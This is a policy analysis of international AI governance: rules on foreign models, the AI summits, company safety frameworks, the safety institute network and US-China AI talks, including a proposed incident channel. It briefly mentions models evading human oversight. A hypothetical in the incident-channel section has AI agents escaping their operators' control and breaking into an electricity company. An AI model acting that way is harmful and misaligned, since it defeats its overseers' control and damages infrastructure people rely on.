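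| US disclosure plan | Origin | The duty disappears |
| China's registration rules | Public service in China | Same rules, but a foreign company would find them harder to meet |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Computation and revenue | None |
| EU AI Act | Mostly computation | None |
| Amodei's testing proposal | Dangerous ability | None |

The American bills exclude models by country of origin. This can make sense for the Defense Department, since a rival government might influence a developer, and a hidden fault in a military system could be disastrous. It makes less sense as protection against criminals, who can download the model whether or not the Pentagon buys it. A ban on all commercial use, the idea behind the July dispute, would have been similarly weak against criminals and would have benefited American developers much more. China's rules exclude foreign models mainly through their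 political requirements.

The state laws use size mainly to exempt developers, so they favour small American developers over large ones. The EU's law comes closer to selecting models by danger, because it ignores revenue and lets officials correct the threshold. Only the proposal to test all capable models would do so directly. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) likewise argues for treating Chinese models like any others. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) also rejects both a ban and inaction.

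Such a duty would still affect rivals unequally. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. If an open model fails a test with its safeguards removed, its developer can't fix that by adding a filter on its own computers, but the developer of a closed American model with the same abilities could. The difference would be fair if the filter kept criminals out and evaluators also checked how well the company guarded its weights against theft. Amodei's reply did not define "sufficiently capable", and the effect on competition depends heavily on who does. Small developers would have reason to suspect that the rule was meant to shut them out if the threshold followed Anthropic's latest product. Anthropic would have to meet the threshold first if it were based on a measured ability, such as helping a novice make a pandemic virus.

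## Whether summit declarations restrain the AI powers

Amodei wanted compulsory testing to be global, which would require an agreement between governments. Since 2023 governments have held four large AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. None of the summits' declarations is legally binding or provides for inspectors or penalties. A declaration could still restrain the AI powers if it led them to do something burdensome that they would not have done anyway.

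### Four summits

| Summit | Who endorsed the main texts | What they promised | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To study the risks of frontier AI together and write policies to match | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | To cooperate on safety, and to work out shared thresholds for severe risk | China |
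| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable, and to avoid concentrated markets | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | To widen access to AI and share tools voluntarily | No leading AI power |

The Bletchley text is the most direct about catastrophe. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They agreed that developers had a strong responsibility to test such models. But they promised only to study the risks and write their own policies, which could differ from country to country, so each government could sign without changing its plans.

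The hosts and guests were also competing for influence. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wanted his country to be the home of global AI safety regulation. President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit, and his administration announced its own safety institute during it. The most practical result came on the second day, when a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

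In Seoul the leaders' session included the United States, eight of its allies and Singapore, and their declaration promised to protect "democratic values". China attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign its statement. That was a loss, because the statement was more specific than any from the other summits. It described two severe risks: a model that helps non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight. The ministers also hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready for the next summit.

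The Paris summit produced no thresholds. The French hosts gave more attention to access, jobs, energy use and avoiding concentrated markets. The last goal suited France, whose leading developer, Mistral, is much smaller than its American rivals. President Macron used the occasion to announce 109 billion euros of investment in French AI.

The American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. Vance wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, criticised European regulation and warned against cheap technology from authoritarian governments. He also said that when a large incumbent requests safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. That question is fair, but Vance also used the speech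 to urge other countries to choose American products.

Britain refused to sign for almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about the harder questions of national security. Britain denied following the United States, although it was hoping for a trade deal with Trump and had a reason not to leave him isolated. Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern about national security. It also had one of the best government testing programmes in the world, so its refusal to sign is weak evidence of how seriously it took the danger.

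Almost everyone could sign the New Delhi declaration because it required so little. Governments promised to spread computing power, data and skills more widely, and endorsed voluntary, industry-led safety measures. Kratsios, from the White House, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still signed. India used the week to present itself as the voice of poorer countries and to join Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Several leading companies promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, which can expose safeguards that work in English but fail in Hindi. Neither promise deals directly with weapons or loss of control.

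A declaration that every government must accept can be no stricter than the least willing government will allow. Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, and catastrophic risk went from being the main subject to a minor one.

### Whether companies kept their Seoul promises

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed and four more joined later. The first group included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining what it would do as a model approached them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies would set their own thresholds,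 though they were expected to consider outside views.

By late 2025 twelve of the 20 companies had published frameworks. Three had done so before they signed: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind four days before the summit. The other nine followed, with Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publishing in the last days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably affected at least what companies published. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve, although Zhipu and 16 other Chinese companies had signed similar promises drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024.

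In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the twelve would have reached only 52%. Most of the companies had set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and had not specified what level of AI ability would make them pause development.

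The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke two thirds of its promises. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. But the lack of a set point at which to pause is serious, because without one the promise not to develop a model in the extreme case means little.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping a similar set of promises, made to President Biden in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores cover only public disclosures, some of those companies may have had good security that they didn't describe.

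Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a first, short account of the model's safety tests. This led to the best-known accusation that a company had broken its Seoul commitments, and sixty British members of parliament later signed a letter making that charge. Google said it was honouring the commitments. Their wording is open to dispute because it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model.

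Companies have also weakened their frameworks and given competition as the reason. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards already in place, arguing that it made little sense to stay bound while competitors went ahead. These changes affect the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments and are what one would expect if rivalry weakens rules more than it distorts them.

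The promises to publish safety frameworks have lasted better because legislators took them up. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both call for frameworks much like those promised in Seoul. Critics of the leading companies correctly predicted that voluntary promises would become requirements, but they expected those requirements to fall on newcomers, and California exempts smaller companies from publishing a framework.

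### The network of safety institutes

In Seoul the leaders also agreed to link their governments' testing bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: the United States, Britain, the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. They have since run joint tests of models and AI agents in several languages, partly to find out how much the testing method affects the results. Governments will need to know this if they ever want a common threshold, because testers who measure differently cannot enforce the same limit.

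In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name suits the American government, which also uses measurement to compare American companies with foreign ones. But it also accurately describes the members' joint testing, which is useful whatever their motives if the measurements are good.

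China has never been a member, which *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls unfortunate. Chinese developers therefore face American and British tests that their government had no part in designing, and they can easily dismiss a bad result as a competitor's criticism. In February 2025 Chinese institutions formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese government institute began to offer an alternative to the American and British tests by inviting organisations everywhere to pool their own, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

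### Geneva, Shanghai and Washington

Since the New Delhi summit, governments have been choosing between rival forums. The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its agenda covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

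Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which may explain the governments' ranking. A government whose country has no frontier developer has little to test but would gain much from access to chips and training.

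The 40-member panel describes the evidence without recommending policies, because its co-chairs feared that recommendations would make it look political. This may help it keep the trust of rival governments, but it leaves the Dialogue to set safety duties based on the evidence. The Dialogue set none in Geneva, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

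At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai later that July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in poorer regions, which matches if China is the twenty-ninth. Chinese officials plan to put the headquarters in Shanghai and describe the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Such a body would give China a standing group of supporters for its doctrine of equal rights to develop AI, but it would not inspect data centres or decide which models are too dangerous to release. Some of the Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times treated the number of partners as a measure of China's success and thought it had frightened Washington into asking for talks. Unlike a one-off summit, a permanent organisation could take on safety work later if its members wanted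 it to.

The American forums are no more demanding. Pax Silica grew to 24 signatories in June, when the EU, Germany and eight others joined, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement in favour of AI-led growth. These agreements are about supply and investment, but one part could help with safety. The State Department is paying for a system to track shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama's ports, and a government that can trace chips is better able to check compliance with an agreement on how people use them.

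In November the United States and nine other countries signed a further agreement on AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry responded that AI belonged to all humanity and that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. China was not invited into the American group, but China's own organisation also divides countries into members and outsiders.

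The G7, a group of rich democracies, was more specific at its June summit in Évian. Its leaders agreed on measures to protect children, including making chatbots adapt to a user's age and acting jointly against AI-generated images of child abuse. They could all support these measures because the harms give none of them an advantage. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents, the one safety subject on which the United States and China have since made a deal.

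### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The two governments described each meeting differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
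| Washington, September | A Super Intelligence Dialogue, a channel for incidents, and agreement to say "super intelligence" | An artificial intelligence dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans to be involved in military decisions that use AI | Closer communication on security risks, with AI always under human control |

After the May meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about keeping powerful models from non-state actors. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's version, in which the two countries would promote AI's development and improve its governance. China had good reason to leave out Bessent's aim, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and a promise to keep such models from non-state actors could be read as a promise to stop publishing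 them.

The American and Chinese texts from September match closely on the main points. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", a further exchange by November, and a channel for incidents. The Chinese list of eight results, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), includes the same three elements and adds that the two armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

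Only the American side reported an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", and the Chinese list uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Trump's evidence was that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Two months later, Xinhua still reported Xi using "artificial intelligence" and Trump using "super intelligence". The name matters little for safety, but the episode shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what the other has accepted.

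The same caution applies to the military pledge, which would matter a great deal. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but in the same interview he limited this to "major" operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's general remark about human control but no military pledge. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

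A pledge can be useful without being a bargain, as when Biden and Xi both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his commitment conditional on the other's, since each thought the restraint wise for his own country. For the same reason, the statement may not have changed either country's plans.

### Whether the dialogue has met

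American and Chinese officials held a first exchange on AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's September visit, according to 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). The Chinese side called it candid and constructive. 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that when a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry referred him to the department responsible.

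On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel, and Bessent reported no decision on testing when he returned. Although the leaders talked about AI, neither government has announced a result from the formal dialogue they had planned for that month.

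The incident channel is also unfinished. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear in September which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the two governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

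Part of the difficulty is who conducts the talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade negotiators took on AI because they already met often, and the talks are likely to lean towards export controls as a result. MacCarthy and Schonander want chips kept out of the dialogue altogether. They recall that when the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade disputes. Disputes over chips were still fresh in Shenzhen, since the Commerce Department had tightened its rules that week.

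MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings of specialists who would share methods for testing models and preventing misuse. Neither country would have to give anything up. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to go further, with agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Such agreements would do more to reduce the danger if they worked, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

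### Why an incident channel might survive rivalry

A warning about an accident is valuable to both countries whoever is ahead. Suppose AI agents from an American company escape their operators' control and break into a Chinese electricity company. Officials in Beijing have to decide quickly whether this is an accident or an attack. Say that they start by thinking there is a 30% chance that it is deliberate. They also believe that the American government would send a warning in 80% of accidents, and would send a false one to disguise 20% of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack is deliberate becomes

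(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8),

or about 10%. The warning makes retaliation much less likely, which is good for both countries. It doesn't slow down either country's developers, and neither government has to count the other's chips or agree on how likely a catastrophe is. The channel therefore avoids several of the conditions that make a limit on training so hard to negotiate.

A common threshold for dangerous models would delay some companies more than others, wherever governments set it. Principles such as openness and inclusion avoid that problem only because they are so vague that each government can claim to follow them already. They are easy to sign, and just as easy for a new government to refuse when it wants to make a political point, as the United States did in Paris.

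The channel could also do harm. By the same arithmetic, the chance that the attack is deliberate rises to about 63% if no warning arrives, but the American government might be silent only because the company had not told it. The incident reports that California and New York require go to state officials and can take days. For the channel to work, companies in both countries would have to report to their national governments much faster.

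Governments also have reasons to keep quiet. A warning is worth sending if

*q* × *L* > *k*,

where *q* is how much the warning lowers the chance of retaliation, *L* is the damage that retaliation would do, and *k* is the cost of admitting the accident. If retaliation would cost 10 billion dollars and the admission 1 billion, a government should send any warning that cuts the chance of retaliation by more than ten percentage points. An accident that never leaves the laboratory carries no risk of retaliation, so *q* is zero and the government has no selfish reason to report it. Yet a near miss of that kind may be the most useful to other developers, who could check whether their own models do the same thing. The channel is thus better suited to preventing a war over an AI accident than to preventing the accident.

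Cold War precedents are somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any nuclear accident that might lead to war. The hotline still exists, more than twenty years after the ABM Treaty ended. But even with a hotline, Soviet leaders said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986 until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months of the explosion, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Investigators may find it much harder to trace an attack by AI agents than a radioactive cloud, which would make staying silent more tempting.

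China's record with the United States is less encouraging. It suspended several military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. The following February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both times, Beijing withheld communication in protest when a misunderstanding was most likely. An AI channel would be more likely to stay open if technical staff ran it every day, tested it regularly and could answer an alert without a minister's approval. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.
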